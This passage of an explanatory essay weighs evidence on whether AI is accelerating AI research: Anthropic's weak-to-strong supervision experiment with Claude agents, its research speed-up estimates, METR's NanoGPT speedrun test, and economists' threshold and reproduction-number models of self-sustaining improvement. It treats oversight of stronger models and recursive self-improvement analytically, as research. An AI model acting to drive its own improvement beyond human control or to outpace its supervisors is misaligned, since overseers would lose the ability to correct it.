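In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to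 full-size models.

### How much faster research goes

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in a risk report published in August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. This is the company's most direct statement about the pace of its research, and it is much less dramatic than its figures on code. The estimate is the company's own judgment rather than an experimental result, but it does cover research as a whole.

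It is also compatible with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI speeds up part of the work fourfold and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up less than twofold if that part previously took less than two-thirds of the time. The staff may have answered accurately about the tasks they had in mind, while experiments, reviews and decisions took as long as before.

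Large gains on a task can produce small gains in progress. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much the original program can be improved.

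METR tried a similar task with much less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, averaging about 4% each. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain. It then let six AI models start from a highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

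*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones first. A company that buys the robot gets a large harvest on the first day, but the robot won't necessarily keep picking at that rate. Similarly, the easy improvements that the agent finds first can make AI research look faster for a few months without changing how quickly researchers find the harder ones.

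### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI had doubled the pace of research, progress might not keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could speed up its own improvement with no growth in human staff or computing. They multiply three quantities, and the result must be greater than one:

- the return to research
- the increase in research effort from better AI
- the increase in AI capability from more efficient algorithms

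They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They estimate the third quantity at about 6.5 from the relation between training compute and scores. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5) for the acceleration to sustain itself.

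Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no help at the start of that period and the full fourfold gain at the end, each point added about 9% to research effort. That is below the threshold, even though the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research effort would have had to rise about tenfold over the 16 points to reach the threshold. If we instead use Anthropic's statement that its research is less than twice as fast, each point added at most about 4%.

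The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates, again assuming that research effort grows threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
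| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 4 times | Training and running language models | 12% |
| 10 times | All improvements to the software | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The economists' conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore depends on a growth rate that could be very wrong. The 4% figure is below every threshold in the table, so their conclusion is more likely to hold if Anthropic has judged its own pace correctly.

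Both percentages are also averages over 16 points, and the latest points may have added more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note from METR (2026), two of them say that the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the model, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

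An acceleration could also start and then stop. AI might quickly improve one part of a training process but not another. If each part uses half of the computing, perfecting one of them can at most double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could accelerate mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making programs run faster, while AI improves more slowly at the rest of the economy's work. The loop would then sustain itself as long as those were the tasks AI research needed.

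Burtsev (2026) explains in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* why fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one used for epidemics, that compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is above one, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. In his basic model, more money, staff or computing speeds up progress without changing the number. A company can therefore advance very quickly with a number below one, and a company that has just crossed the threshold can show no visible acceleration.

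The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the effect can grow. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement grows by at most half every six months, no matter how much research the company does in between.

Burtsev's model also supports Tyler's complaint that a test confined to Intel was "the wrong sum". Suppose an improvement at one of two similar AI companies leads to further improvements worth 70% as much at the same company and 40% as much at the other. Each company's own loop would die out, but across both companies each improvement would lead to further ones worth 110% as much. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures cover only what happens inside each company, so even accurate figures could leave out a loop that runs through the whole industry.

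Better data from the companies would narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The economists would also like a randomized trial that compares researchers who have more capable AI models with researchers who have less capable ones. It would resemble Yudkowsky's thought experiment with sealed computers from the future, but a company could run it by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one.
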